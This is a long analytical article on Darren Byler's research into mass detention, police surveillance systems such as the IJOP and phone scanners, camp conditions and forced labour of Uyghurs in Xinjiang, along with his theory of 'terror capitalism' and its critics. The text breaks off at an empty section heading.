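# Darren Byler on surveillance technology in Xinjiang and terror capitalism

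## Byler's career, his sources and the events in Xinjiang

Darren Byler is an American anthropologist who studies how the Chinese state polices and detains Uyghurs and puts them to work. The Uyghurs are a Turkic-speaking Muslim people of about 11 million in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. Byler is an associate professor of international studies at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, according to the university's *Issues and experts* (2026). From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims without trial in closed facilities, for what the state calls training.

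Most accounts explain the events in Xinjiang as the cruelty of an authoritarian state, according to Society and Space's *Terror Capitalism review*. Byler agrees that the system is cruel, but he also asks why the state built it and who makes money from it. He argues that calling a people potential terrorists opens up their data, land and labour to the state and private companies, and he calls this "terror capitalism".

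### Settlement, violence and the People's War on Terror

When the Communist Party took power in 1949, the Han, China's ethnic majority, made up less than 5 percent of Xinjiang's population and the Uyghurs about 80 percent. Former soldiers settled the north of the region as farmers in the 1950s. The south, where most Uyghurs lived, changed much less, and many villagers there did not meet a native Chinese speaker until the 1990s, as Byler (2018) recounts in his doctoral dissertation, *Spirit Breaking*.

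After the Soviet Union collapsed, officials in Beijing worried that the new states of Central Asia would support a Uyghur independence movement. They also wanted cheap domestic cotton for the clothing factories of the east. Infrastructure investment in Xinjiang rose from 7.3 billion yuan in 1991 to 16.5 billion in 1994. A highway crossed the Taklamakan desert by 1995, the railway reached Kashgar by 1999, and Han settlers followed. The area under cotton doubled between 1990 and 1997. Han farmers received subsidised housing and land, while many Uyghur farmers had to give up mixed crops to meet cotton quotas. They had to sell their cotton at low fixed prices to state firms, which resold it at the market price.

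Oil and gas came next and by the 2000s brought in nearly half of the region's revenue. Uyghur migrants told Byler that banks turned them down for loans and that landlords replaced them with Han tenants. He concludes that Xinjiang had become a "classic peripheral colony", shipping raw materials east and buying finished goods back. His economic figures come largely from the researcher Nicolas Becquelin's earlier work. They also complicate his conclusion, because the central government was paying for nearly two-thirds of the region's budget, so wealth also flowed into Xinjiang.

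In July 2009 Uyghurs in Ürümchi, the regional capital, protested after Han workers at a factory in southern China killed Uyghur co-workers. The protest turned into widespread violence that, by Byler's account, left hundreds dead and thousands injured. The city government then began to demolish Uyghur migrant neighbourhoods. At about the same time 3G networks reached the countryside, and many Uyghurs found Islamic teachers abroad through their phones. Byler says that most of them took up mainstream Sunni practice and only a small minority adopted a conservative political Islam, but officials spoke of "Talibanization".

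By May 2014 Uyghur attackers had carried out mass killings at a railway station in Kunming and a street market in Ürümchi, as well as a suicide bombing at Ürümchi's railway station. On 26 May the regional Party secretary, Zhang Chunxian, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, announced the "People's War on Terror". Byler does not dispute that the attacks happened or that they killed civilians. He objects that officials could then apply the word "terrorism" to a protest over land, or even the theft of sheep, if Uyghurs and Han were on opposite sides.

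One of the first measures required Uyghur migrants from the countryside to return to their home towns and get a pass before they could live in a city. Byler estimates, from interviews with officials and failed applicants, that only about one in ten succeeded. Around 300,000 had to leave Ürümchi. Police began detaining people for unapproved religious practice that summer. A much larger wave of detentions began in February 2017 and also included Kazakhs and Hui (Chinese-speaking Muslims).

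### How many people, and what Beijing says

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people went through the camps. The familiar figure of one million comes from two 2018 estimates, which Batke examined in detail in *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from?* (2019).

Adrian Zenz, a social scientist, started from a leaked list received by a Uyghur exile media organisation in Turkey. The list gave about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties. Zenz selected 27 counties where nearly everyone was Uyghur, Kazakh or Kyrgyz and found 693,273 detainees among 4.45 million adults. (Batke gives this as 12.3 percent, but the two numbers give about 15.6.) He rounded down to 10 percent, halved that for areas with a Han majority, and reached an upper estimate of just over one million.

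Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a nonprofit in Washington, interviewed eight Uyghurs from eight villages in southern Xinjiang. They guessed that between 8 and 20 percent of the people in their own villages had been detained. The group averaged these guesses, rounded the result down to 10 percent, and applied that rate to the whole region, which gave 1.1 million detainees.

Eight people are a small sample for estimating a regional total, and the two estimates agree partly because both were rounded. Still, a leaked official count and villagers' impressions are very different kinds of evidence, and both indicated that at least a tenth of the population had been detained in the places they covered. Satellite images and government budgets showed construction and spending on a scale consistent with this. Batke concluded that the figure is credible but not precise, which seems right.

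Later estimates still vary widely. Morgret's *Concentration Camps in China for Uyghurs and Other Turkic Muslims* (2019) gives the US government's range as 800,000 to possibly more than two million. Zenz raised his estimate to 1.8 million in November 2019, according to Radio Free Asia's *Expert Says 1.8 Million Uyghurs, Muslim Minorities Held in Xinjiang's Internment Camps*, then gave a looser "perhaps 1-2 million" in his *Select Committee Written Testimony* (2023). Byler's figure in 2023 was "as many as 1.5 million". In *Uyghur Genocide and Concentrated Reeducation Camps in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region* (2024), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, collected outside estimates of 800,000 to three million for 2017 to 2021 and acknowledged that the agencies do not know the number. The estimates differ partly because some analysts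 count the people inside at a given moment and others count everyone who passed through.

ODNI reports that since 2019 the authorities have moved many detainees out of the camps, some into factories, some back home under surveillance, and others into prison with long sentences. The figures for prosecutions and imprisonment are firmer because some come from Chinese authorities. In 2022, the regional government reported more than half a million prosecutions since 2017, though only some were part of the security campaign. Nongovernmental groups estimated in 2024 that more than 400,000 people were still in prison.

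In August 2018 Chinese representatives told a UN committee that "there is no such thing as re-education centers". By October the regional government had written the centres into law, and a government spokesperson called foreign estimates of the numbers "defamatory". The Chinese government has since said that courts punish serious acts of terrorism and extremism, while people with minor cases go to a "Vocational Education and Training Centre" for education and rehabilitation. According to the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang, the government also maintains that these centres have been closed since 2019.

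That office, OHCHR (2022), published the assessment on 31 August 2022, minutes before High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet's term ended. China opposed its release in a diplomatic note, which The Geneva Observer published as *Note verbale on China's position*. The UN staff paid particular attention to China's own laws, policies and data, and also interviewed former detainees. They found "a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention" and concluded that China's actions may amount to crimes against humanity, according to Axios' *UN report finds "serious human rights violations" in Xinjiang* (2022). They also identified patterns of torture or other cruel treatment, as ICIJ reported in *UN reports China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang camps*. The UN assessment is more guarded than the position of the US government, which calls the campaign a genocide, but it is hard to reconcile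 with a job-training programme.

### From photojournalism to Simon Fraser

Byler came to anthropology from photojournalism, according to Simon Fraser University's *Faculty news*. He studied history and visual journalism at Kent State University, worked briefly as a photo editor in New York, and took a master's degree in East Asian studies at Columbia. He earned his doctorate from the University of Washington in 2018 with the dissertation *Spirit Breaking*. According to Allegra Laboratory's *Darren Byler*, he lectured there for a year, then became a postdoctoral researcher on the China Made project at the University of Colorado before moving to Simon Fraser.

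Byler makes most of his argument in three books. *In the Camps* (2021) is a short narrative book for general readers about how internment and high-tech surveillance affect the people subjected to them. It draws on thousands of government documents and many hours of interviews with detainees and camp workers, according to ChinaFile (2021). *Terror Capitalism* (2022) is a scholarly ethnography of young Uyghur men in Ürümchi that sets out his theory in full. *Xinjiang Year Zero* (2022, though his university dates it to 2021), which he edited with Ivan Franceschini and Nicholas Loubere, is a free undergraduate textbook with chapters by more than a dozen authors.

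He also co-translated *The Backstreets* (2022), a novel by the Uyghur writer Perhat Tursun, who disappeared into the camp system in 2018. Translating was part of Byler's research. He told Ke (2023), in the interview *Darren Byler on his book, Terror Capitalism*, that reading and translating literature with Uyghur and Han friends had helped ground his writing in their concepts and experience.

In 2023 *Terror Capitalism* won the Margaret Mead Award from the Society for Applied Anthropology and the American Anthropological Association, and shared the Society for Cultural Anthropology's Gregory Bateson prize. The newest article on Simon Fraser University's *Darren Byler* page was published in 2024 and is about the camp as a kind of classroom. The page also lists a forthcoming book, *Thinking with Violence*, on the history of policing, prisons and education in the region.

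Many readers know Byler from magazines and newspapers. In 2019 he published "Ghost World" in *Logic*, a technology magazine, and "China's hi-tech war on its Muslim minority", a long read in the *Guardian*. His curriculum vitae lists them as separate works and places "Ghost World" among his peer-reviewed articles, which is a little surprising for a magazine piece. Also in 2019, he became a paid consultant and columnist for SupChina, a New York news and business site later renamed The China Project.

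The Xinjiang government responded to this public work by accusing him of being a CIA agent, and the state-run *Global Times* called him an anti-China figure who fabricates allegations of genocide and crimes against humanity. Byler replied on National Public Radio in December 2019 that he was "absolutely not affiliated with the U.S. government", had never been and never would be. His curriculum vitae does list three fellowships from the US Department of Education, for 2011 to 2013, to study Uyghur. These are language scholarships for students, and nothing else on the list suggests intelligence work.

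### What his claims rest on

Byler did more than 24 months of fieldwork in Xinjiang between 2011 and 2018, much of it in 2014 and 2015. He lived near Black Shell Mountain, an informal Uyghur settlement in Ürümchi, and interviewed dozens of Uyghur and Han migrants in Uyghur and Chinese. Many were artists, writers or media workers. About 20 became key informants, whom he met often over meals, in mosques and in tea houses. He also interviewed some urban planners and police. Nearly everyone at the centre of the work is a man. Byler says this is because the security campaign targeted young Uyghur men first and because he is a man himself. He warns that these men's voices are "not representative of the whole" of life in the region.

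Most of that fieldwork came before the mass camps, so for the camps Byler depends on material he gathered later. He listed his research for New Mexico legislators in July 2023, in *AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*. By his count, he had done 26 months of research in Xinjiang and Kazakhstan and interviewed 15 former detainees, about 50 relatives of detainees, and 15 people who had worked in camps, prisons or surveillance. His sources also included hundreds of thousands of internal police files and thousands of public documents from government and industry.

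Interviews on this scale can show that a practice exists and how it works step by step, especially when people who do not know each other describe the same thing and a police file also records it. But interviews with fifteen former detainees cannot show how common a practice was, and they give little indication of the average length of detention or the share of detainees who ended up in factories. The fifteen are also not a random sample, because anyone who can speak to a foreign researcher has left the camp and, in most cases, probably the country. Interviews in Kazakhstan are likely to over-represent Kazakhs and people with family across the border. Many of the relatives know what happened only at second hand.

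Hearsay was already a difficulty in the dissertation. In 2014 a young man whom Byler calls Alim told him that guards were raping women in a prison near his home town. Alim had heard this from a relative posted there. Byler grants that some stories he heard seemed incomplete or only partly true, but argues that even where a claim was false, that type of violence "was probably occurring nonetheless, or it would soon". This is a persuasive description of how fear spreads but too loose a rule of evidence, because it would count a false report in favour of the general claim. Later testimony supports him on this point. ODNI lists sexual abuse among the conditions that many former detainees and some former camp officials describe.

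The Turkologist Michael Reinhard Heß is more critical. In *A Complex System of Suppression*, Heß (2023) praises *Terror Capitalism* for presenting the Uyghurs' own view directly, but questions its rigour. In his view, Byler risks mistaking his own premises for those of his informants, who are often his friends. Heß also finds errors of translation. Byler translates *yoq*, a word Uyghurs use of people whom the police have taken, as "don't exist". Heß thinks this wrongly suggests that they are dead, when the word may mean only that they are absent. The correction affects Byler's account of how Uyghurs experience these disappearances much more than it affects whether the police took people away, on which the UN office and the Xinjiang government's own prosecution figures offer separate evidence.

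The police files are the best check on the interviews because officers produced them for their own use. But they are limited in that they come from a single contractor, Landasoft, which Byler compares to the American data firm Palantir.

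## How the surveillance system picks people out and detains them

Byler describes a fairly fixed sequence. The authorities collect data about everyone in Xinjiang, and a police data system combines it and flags some people. Officials question those people and send them to a camp, to prison, or home under watch. Other researchers have reverse-engineered some of the software and read some of the same police files, so readers can check much of his account.

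### Collecting the data

Much of the data came from what officials called a health check. Byler's *In the Camps* describes how police used these "physicals for all" to scan people's faces and irises, record their voices, and take fingerprints, blood and DNA. According to government figures he cites in *Ghost World*, 18.8 million of the region's 21.8 million people underwent the checks.

Checkpoints used cameras to compare a person's face with the photograph on their identity card. In Allegra Lab's *Totalizing Infrastructures*, Byler describes going through one in Turpan in 2018. Two lanes had face scanners, metal detectors and "data doors", which matched the SIM card in a person's phone to their identity card. In the third lane, a Uyghur police assistant opened a plain metal gate for anyone who looked Han.

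The state also sent 1.1 million civilians to stay with Uyghur families for a week at a time as uninvited guests. These "big brothers and sisters" pressed their hosts to drink and smoke, brought meat without saying whether it was halal, and gave the children sweets to get them to talk about their parents. What they learned went into police databases.

Police also searched phones. Uyghurs had to install an app called Clean Net Guard, and police contractors at checkpoints plugged phones into handheld scanners. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) gives the best measure of what the app found. It draws on the leaked Ürümchi police files that Byler also uses. These include a master list of about 50,000 photo, audio and video files that police considered "violent and terrorist". The list identifies each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's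 contents. The app computes hashes for the files on a phone and reports any that match the list. Nearly all the hashes on the master list also appear in a list that the *New York Times* extracted from a second police app, so the master list is very probably genuine.

Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones and found listed files on about 1,400 of them. Of the roughly 1,000 different files it matched, 57 percent were common religious material, such as readings of the Quran, and about 9 percent had violent content. Of the flagged phones, however, about 42 percent held violent or gruesome material, 12 percent held common religious material, and nearly half held files that Human Rights Watch could not identify.

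Forbidden files on phones cannot explain most of the detentions. Only about one in 850 of the phones searched had a match for a forbidden file, but Byler found that police had detained between 5 and 10 percent of ethnic minority adults in the Ürümchi neighbourhoods with the best police records. Muslims are less than a fifth of the city's population. Even if they owned every flagged phone and only a fifth of the phones searched, the match rate among them would be about 0.6 percent. Similarly, only about a tenth of the more than 2,000 camp detainees on a leaked list from Aksu prefecture were there because they, or a relative, had downloaded or shared forbidden material.

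### Combining it and flagging people

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police system that brings these records together. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, officials use the app to enter personal details, from blood type to the colour of a car, and to report anything suspicious. The central system also sends them "investigative missions" about particular people.

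A mission might start, for example, because a household used more electricity than normal, a phone went "off-grid", or someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person or had a relative who had just got a new phone number. The officer visits, picks an explanation from a menu and records whether the police should look further. For high electricity use, the choices include new appliances, renovation, being a farmer and "no explanation". The app also includes questions about 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. When a checkpoint recognises a person on a watch list, officers can receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

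According to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), the IJOP apparently flagged the people on the Aksu list, and officials then evaluated them before sending them to the camps. The reasons officials recorded could be very vague. PBS's *Leaked data shows how China detained Uighurs due to religion* quotes "minor religious infection" and "thinking is hard to grasp" from another set of leaked records. In the Ürümchi files Byler found people detained for joining a Quran study group on the messaging app WeChat or for contacting family in Muslim-majority countries, often before either was an offence.

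Interrogation made it hard to get off the list. Byler told ChinaFile that police presumed guilt once the system had marked someone untrustworthy, and beat people harder if they insisted they were innocent. In *Primo Levi, Camp Power, and Terror Capitalism*, published in Made in China Journal, he explains that detainees learned to confess to a "middle guilt", enough to show a good attitude but too little for a prison sentence. A convincing confession often had to name someone guiltier, such as the friend who had first invited the detainee to the study group, which gave police new people to question.

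### Ten traits and 75 signs

Neighbourhood officials also scored people on paper. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms* reproduces a form that the Uyghur poet Tahir Hamut Izgil carried out of China in 2017. Everyone started with 100 points and lost 10 for each of ten traits that applied to them. A score of 80 or more meant "trustworthy", 50 to 70 meant "ordinary", and 40 or less meant "untrustworthy", which carried a high risk of detention.

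A hypothetical Uyghur woman of 30 works in a shop and is not religious. She once visited her sister in one of the 26 countries that the form treats as linked to terrorism, fell ill there, and came home after her visa expired.

| Trait on the form | Applies to her? | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 to 55 | Yes | 90 |
| Uyghur | Yes | 80 |
| Unemployed | No | 80 |
| Holds a passport | Yes | 70 |
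| Prays daily | No | 70 |
| Has religious knowledge | No | 70 |
| Has visited one of the 26 countries | Yes | 60 |
| Overstayed a visa | Yes | 50 |
| Has contacts abroad | Yes | 40 |
| Teaches children at home | No | 40 |

She is rated "untrustworthy" even though she has never prayed. She lost 40 points for one family visit because the form counts it four times, as a passport, a destination, a late return and a foreign contact. A Han woman who made the same trip would score 50 and be rated "ordinary".

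Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk* describes a July 2017 list of actual scores for 13 Uyghur residents of one Ürümchi neighbourhood. An 85-year-old man who prayed daily and had been to a flagged country scored 50. An unemployed man of 29 scored 70. The other eleven scored 80 or more, so nobody on the list fell into the lowest group. Thirteen people are too few to show how many Uyghurs the scheme caught. Both documents also come from Ürümchi, and other places may have used different thresholds.

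Officials also had a list of 75 signs of extremism, which carried no points in the examples Byler gives. The selection he showed New Mexico legislators in 2023 included fasting, wearing a beard or hijab under the age of 55, giving up alcohol or cigarettes, telling people not to swear, eating breakfast before sunrise during Ramadan, and failing to grieve publicly at a funeral. The list was so broad that an official who wanted a reason to suspect a practising Muslim could nearly always find one.

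### Faces labelled as Uyghur

Face recognition identifies people by comparing their faces with stored photographs. Chinese companies also sold software to estimate a stranger's ethnicity. Engineers trained it on many pictures of people from different ethnic groups, and it classified faces on the street by the shape and colour of their features. Byler reports that the camera maker Hikvision advertised such a tool for picking out Uyghurs. Advertising is good evidence of what police wanted to buy, but it gives little indication of how well the software worked.

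In ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’*, Byler describes a 2017 plan for Shawan, a small Han-majority town, that included a system able to compare a face with those of 300,000 targeted people in 0.8 seconds. A match is only a probability, and technicians could set the threshold for an alarm by hand. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list, but it also means stopping more people who merely look like them. Of the 4,791 networked cameras in the plan, only 70 were for face recognition, and officials meant to put them at crowded places with clear entrances, including mosques.

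Byler argues that people had to learn to see Uyghurs as a threat before anyone could build this view into software. In *Digital Turban-Head* (2023), he calls this "racial learning", a term from the anthropologist Shanshan Lan. She used it for the way Chinese and Black workers in China learn what each other's race means, partly from ideas that began in Europe and North America. Byler says that schools, state media, banks, courts and police in Xinjiang teach people to see Uyghurs as a threat by treating beards, veils and the Uyghur language as backward or dangerous. Software then turns these signs into automatic alerts. The paper's title comes from a slur for Uyghurs that Byler heard from a taxi driver in 2010.

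Many China scholars avoid the word "race" here. Most of China's 55 official minorities have largely assimilated, and these scholars worry about forcing a Western idea onto a different history. Byler replies that Turkic Muslims, and to some extent Tibetans, are treated differently from other minorities, and that Uyghurs are imprisoned at about six times the national rate.

"Racialised", Byler's word for the system, seems a fair description of how police used it, though it fits the IJOP app's own rules less well. Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the app treats as suspicious has nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, and the system gathers data on everybody. But neutral rules can affect some groups much more than others, and Byler found that about 80 percent of police reports in Ürümchi concerned Muslims. Some practices were also openly ethnic. A person loses ten points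 on the paper form simply for being Uyghur, and the Turpan checkpoint had a lane for people who looked Han.

### Vera Zhou

Vera Zhou, a member of the Hui Muslim minority, was a student at the University of Washington, where Byler was teaching. In 2017 she flew home to Kuytun, a small city in northern Xinjiang, to see her boyfriend. Police noticed that she had used a virtual private network, which gets around China's internet blocks, to open sites such as her university email. For a Muslim, that could count as a sign of religious extremism. As the couple came home from the cinema, officers called her boyfriend, who was Han, and asked him to stop at the police station. They drove her away in a van, telling him he could follow in his own car, and handcuffed her once the van was out of his sight.

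For the next several months Vera shared a cell in a former police station with eleven other Muslim women. One had installed WhatsApp to reach business partners in Kazakhstan. Another sold phones and had let customers register SIM cards with her identity card. Vera's mother, in the United States, asked Byler for a letter on university letterhead. Vera's father took it to the camp with a doctor's letter about Vera's recent cancer. Guards later took her to a hospital for a brief examination and released her about a month after that. It is unclear whether the letters helped.

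She could not leave her neighbourhood without permission. She went to a flag-raising every Monday, reposted whatever her probation officer shared online, and taught a police officer's children English without pay. In the summer of 2019 she went to see a film at a mall and forgot to pretend to be a Han woman who had left her ID card at home. She put her card on the scanner, looked into the camera, and an alarm sounded. As guards pulled her aside, she deleted her social media account and the contacts of people who might get into trouble because of her. Local officials let her off with a warning. She got her passport back and landed in Seattle on 18 September.

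After the alarm she mostly stayed at home, though no guard kept her there. Byler calls this a "digital enclosure", communications scholar Mark Andrejevic's term for the way phones and platforms collect data on what used to be private life. Byler argues that in Xinjiang the same data is also used to restrict people's movements.

Byler was involved in these events, so he is a witness as well as an interviewer. Vera was also luckier than most, because she spoke fluent Mandarin, had a face that passed for Han and had a mother abroad. She thought the Hui had it easy compared with Uyghurs and Kazakhs.

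Other former detainees describe similar alarms, though some of these accounts may be about the same people. In "Ghost World" a young man, whom Byler again calls Alim, sets off an alarm at a mall after his release, and police advise him to stay at home. Human Rights Watch quotes a man it also calls Alim, who tells nearly the same story and may well be the same person. PEN/Opp's *Robots are watching us* describes Yueming Zhou, who is probably Vera, setting off an alarm on her way to a film.

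### Inside the camps

Vera's first cell had no camera, and when the guards were out of earshot the women talked about food, films and Seattle. Then the guards moved them to a cell with cameras and microphones. The lights stayed on all night, and if a woman covered her eyes, a voice from a loudspeaker told her to stop. By day they sat on plastic stools watching lessons on television and were allowed to speak only Mandarin. One new arrival had a photograph of the baby she was still breastfeeding. When guards saw her on camera crying over the photograph, they threatened to take it away.

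Detainees from across the region gave Byler similar descriptions of the camps. Some cameras responded to movement and others recognised faces, he says in *Zero Blind Spots*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The title echoes a phrase from the camp manuals. Many detainees had to use buckets as toilets in front of the cameras. Guards sometimes withheld food until people sang patriotic songs loudly enough.

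The cameras did not prevent abuse. Former detainees told Byler of sexual violence out of the cameras' view, and of guards who hit people on the head, where hair would hide the bruises. He thinks this suggests that local guards were doing things their superiors had not ordered. But a camp worker told him that managers wanted overcrowding and physical discomfort.

The cameras also monitored the staff. Baimurat, a Kazakh police contractor who fled to Kazakhstan in 2019, said in an online interview that a colleague gave a Uyghur detainee a cigarette, and that officers took the colleague away as soon as the detainee had finished smoking it. Another contractor became a detainee because a camera showed him failing to report a note that read "get me out of here". Byler did not conduct the interview but confirmed details of it through an intermediary.

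Byler often draws on Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Vera told her cellmates that their situation was like Anne Frank's. Byler told Made in China Journal that deaths from neglect, disease and abuse occur frequently in the Xinjiang camps, but that "the intentional mass killing of the Nazi death camps appears to be absent". He thinks earlier Chinese or Soviet camps, or the detention camps in occupied Iraq, may be closer parallels.

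Byler takes from Levi a way of writing about power through small details and the idea of the "grey zone", where prisoners and minor functionaries help to run a camp. The idea fits Baimurat, who joined the police partly to protect his family and was told that he would be sent to a camp himself if he quit. It also fits Vera, whom camp staff made a "class monitor" and told to inform on her cellmates. They demoted her when she refused to report a woman for passing notes. The comparison works well for explaining how ordinary people come to run such a place, and Byler does not extend it to extermination.

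### How much of it is automatic

In "Ghost World", Byler describes the IJOP as a deep-learning system that is "always learning". He reports that American experts have doubts and often cite Jathan Sadowski's article "Potemkin AI", on Chinese security technology that does less than claimed. For example, a system in Shenzhen meant to identify jaywalkers sometimes needed workers to gather the data by hand. Byler replies that automated detection of Islamic activity online led to the detention of hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs.

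His reply shows that the system did great harm, but not that its software was advanced. Human Rights Watch found that much of the IJOP seemed to run on simple "if a, then b" rules, and that it might be less sophisticated than officials claimed. The researchers saw only the app, not the central system, so a more advanced program could have been running behind it. Still, one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the work the system required.

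Byler's later work puts much more weight on human labour. His 2023 slides list 60,000 "grid workers" (low-level contractors and neighbourhood staff), about 30,000 regular police and 1.1 million "volunteers". "Digital Turban-Head", from the same year, cites a study's count of 10,700 regular police, 30,870 assistants and 48,010 militia guards hired by 2018. Without the volunteers, both counts come to about 90,000, so they differ mainly in how many people they class as regular police. The slides may have mistakenly included the assistants in that group.

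For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from across China between 2004 and May 2020. They found that coordination between surveillance systems "remains partial at best" and that it was uncertain how well the systems worked. Xinjiang had far more checkpoints and police than other regions, so these national findings may understate what police could do there.

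From 2017 to 2019, the surveillance system was probably best described as a very large set of records, fairly crude rules for flagging people, and a huge workforce to act on the flags. The rules did harm despite being crude, because police treated a flag as proof of guilt and had strong incentives to detain too many people.

### Since 2020

More recent evidence comes mostly from purchasing records. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that C4ADS, a US research group, reviewed 346,298 of them from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. More than 130,000 came from Xinjiang and the Bingtuan, the paramilitary farming organisation there, and ran to April 2025. Terms used across the four regions include "Untrustworthy Persons", "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return" and "Non-Han Persons", the last in an alarm for identifying them. C4ADS (2026) also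 describes data centre projects that appear in Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025.

The categories that police used in 2017 have clearly lasted, and the state is still paying for the surveillance system. Purchasing records cannot show how often alarms go off now or what happens to the people who trigger them. Now that many detainees have left the camps, being flagged may be more likely to lead to questioning, restrictions on movement or formal prosecution than to months in a cell like Vera's.

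## The theory of terror capitalism and its critics

Some people whom the police flagged and detained ended up sewing gloves and clothes in factories. In his theory of terror capitalism, Byler tries to explain how the surveillance, the camps and the factories are connected. In *From Xinjiang to Mississippi*, Byler (2021) defines terror capitalism as "capitalist frontier-making that exploits ethno-racial difference" to build up both capital and state power. A frontier here means a place or a people that companies have not yet been able to fully profit from.

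According to the theory, once the government labels a whole people as potential terrorists, normal legal protections stop applying to them. The state declares an emergency and brings in companies and ordinary citizens to help. The companies gain huge amounts of personal data and workers who cannot refuse a job, while settlers and state firms gain land.

Byler was finishing his dissertation when he came across Shoshana Zuboff's book on "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit from data about people's behaviour. He told Ke that Zuboff examines white middle-class consumers in rich countries, whereas he studied what similar tools do to a racial minority. Uyghurs risk more than the loss of some privacy that consumers may face, because they could go to prison for having the wrong files on a phone.

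Naomi Klein's term "disaster capitalism" describes how businesses and governments profit from responding to disasters. In Byler's theory, terrorism takes the place of the disaster. He rejects the name "counterterrorism capitalism" in his interview with Made in China Journal because it implies that the terrorists came first and the state merely responded. In his view, the system itself produces the "terrorist", both as a legal category and as a target for software to detect. This account fits someone detained over a Quran study group well, but it fits the attackers at Kunming's railway station less well, because they killed civilians regardless of how they were labelled.

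### Enclosure, devaluation and dispossession

*Terror Capitalism* divides the system into three processes. One of them, digital enclosure, kept Vera Zhou at home. Its name comes partly from the land enclosures Marx wrote about, in which landlords fenced off common fields and the peasants who had lived off them had to work for wages. Emma Loizeaux, who reviewed the book for *Society and Space*, explains that for Byler, digital surveillance similarly creates a new class of unfree workers.

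His main example is the arrival of 3G phones. Uyghur men who were losing their farmland joined religious groups online and found some dignity there. Several told Byler that they became pious "because it gave them hope". The state could not yet monitor what Uyghurs wrote on their phones, but once it could, police treated the old messages as evidence. Byler told Ke that possessing five, ten or twenty forbidden items, depending on the type, would probably lead to prosecution, because police took quantity as a sign of intent to distribute, as they do with drugs. Byler's account can be true even if no one planned the phones as a trap.

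Devaluation means that people rank Uyghurs and their work below the Han. Chinese officials and employers talk about *suzhi*, or "quality", a mix of education, manners and productivity modelled on Han norms. Byler contrasts this with *sapa*, a Uyghur idea of value. He compares Han and Uyghur men who had moved to Ürümchi from the countryside. The Han migrants found opportunities in the city and support for their efforts to better themselves. Uyghurs who made a living from traditional trades found that the same effort counted for little.

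Byler uses "dispossession" for the loss of land, labour and control over one's own life. He follows it through the growth of industrial farming, the spread of television and smartphones, and the People's War on Terror, each of which seemed to offer Uyghurs more control over their lives and then took it away. He describes the deepest loss as one in "a relationship of the mind to the self", when people have to denounce online the faith they had recently been proud of. The risk is that one word now covers very different losses. A land record can show that a family lost a field, but the loss of a sense of self can be shown only through long conversations, most of which Byler had with a fairly small circle of men.

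### Gulzira Auelkhan and the glove factory

Gulzira Auelkhan, a 39-year-old Kazakh woman, lived in Kazakhstan with her husband and young daughter. In 2017 she went back to Xinjiang to see her sick father, and the authorities detained her. According to Byler's chapter on factories in *Xinjiang Year Zero*, they considered her untrustworthy because she had been to Kazakhstan and watched Turkish television shows in which women wore hijabs.

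She was detained for 437 days in five places, with periods of house arrest in between. Guards shocked women in her cell with electric batons for spending more than two minutes on the toilet. Before senior officials visited, the women got hair dye to hide the bruises on their scalps. She said her vocational training "lasted one week".

A few days after her release from the camp in late 2018, a village leader brought a document ordering her to work at a glove factory in the city of Ghulja. She recognised the general manager, Wang Xinghua, because she had seen him touring the camp with officials. A bus took the workers to and from a dormitory three kilometres away, and they could visit relatives for a few hours at the weekend. Guards checked their bodies and phones several times a day. During one check, they found a photograph of the factory floor that she had sent to her husband, and interrogators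 strapped her into a chair for many hours. Meanwhile, her husband had seen her in a propaganda video for the factory and petitioned officials in Kazakhstan. Several weeks later she signed a promise never to talk about what had happened, and the authorities let her leave.

Managers promised trainees 600 yuan a month, then halved it to 300 to cover food and the bus. Accounts of her actual pay differ. She told one interviewer that she earned one jiao (a tenth of a yuan, or about 1.5 US cents) per glove, and that she received 220 yuan for a month and a half of work and more than 2,000 gloves. Arab News' *From camps to factories* gives 320 yuan for nearly two months. Byler's figures also differ. His chapter gives about two jiao a pair, which matches her account, but Byler (2022), in *The Camp Fix*, gives about one yuan. The lower rate is more likely, since at one yuan a pair 2,000 gloves would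 have earned her 1,000 yuan. By any of these accounts, she earned far less than the region's lowest minimum wage, which Arab News puts at 820 yuan a month.

Other workers support her story. Erzhan Qurban, a Kazakh man who went to the same factory after nine months in a camp, earned 300 yuan in 53 days. Dina Nurdybai, who worked at a garment factory in a complex where managers locked workers into cubicles, told Byler that she averaged nine yuan a month after deductions. Radio Free Asia's *New Evidence Further Links Xinjiang Company Sanctioned by US to Forced Labor* reports that Gulzira also recognised the industrial park in photographs from a source in Europe. The Chinese government denies any use of forced labour, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *From camps to factories* (2019).

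Most of the theory's steps appear in her case. Officials treated a family connection and some television shows as signs of extremism. After the camp, her identity card set off an alarm at checkpoints, so she could not simply leave the job. Managers said they were teaching the workers "quality", but paid them less than they would have had to pay anyone free to leave. She lost control of her own labour and nearly two years with her daughter.

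Her case does not show anyone taking land or a company making money from her data. It also gives little evidence of how profitable the gloves were. They sold for between $1.50 and $24 a pair, and Byler points out that even the cheapest cost at least ten times what the workers received. But that price also has to cover leather, machines, transport and the seller's costs.

### What Chinese police borrowed from the war on terror

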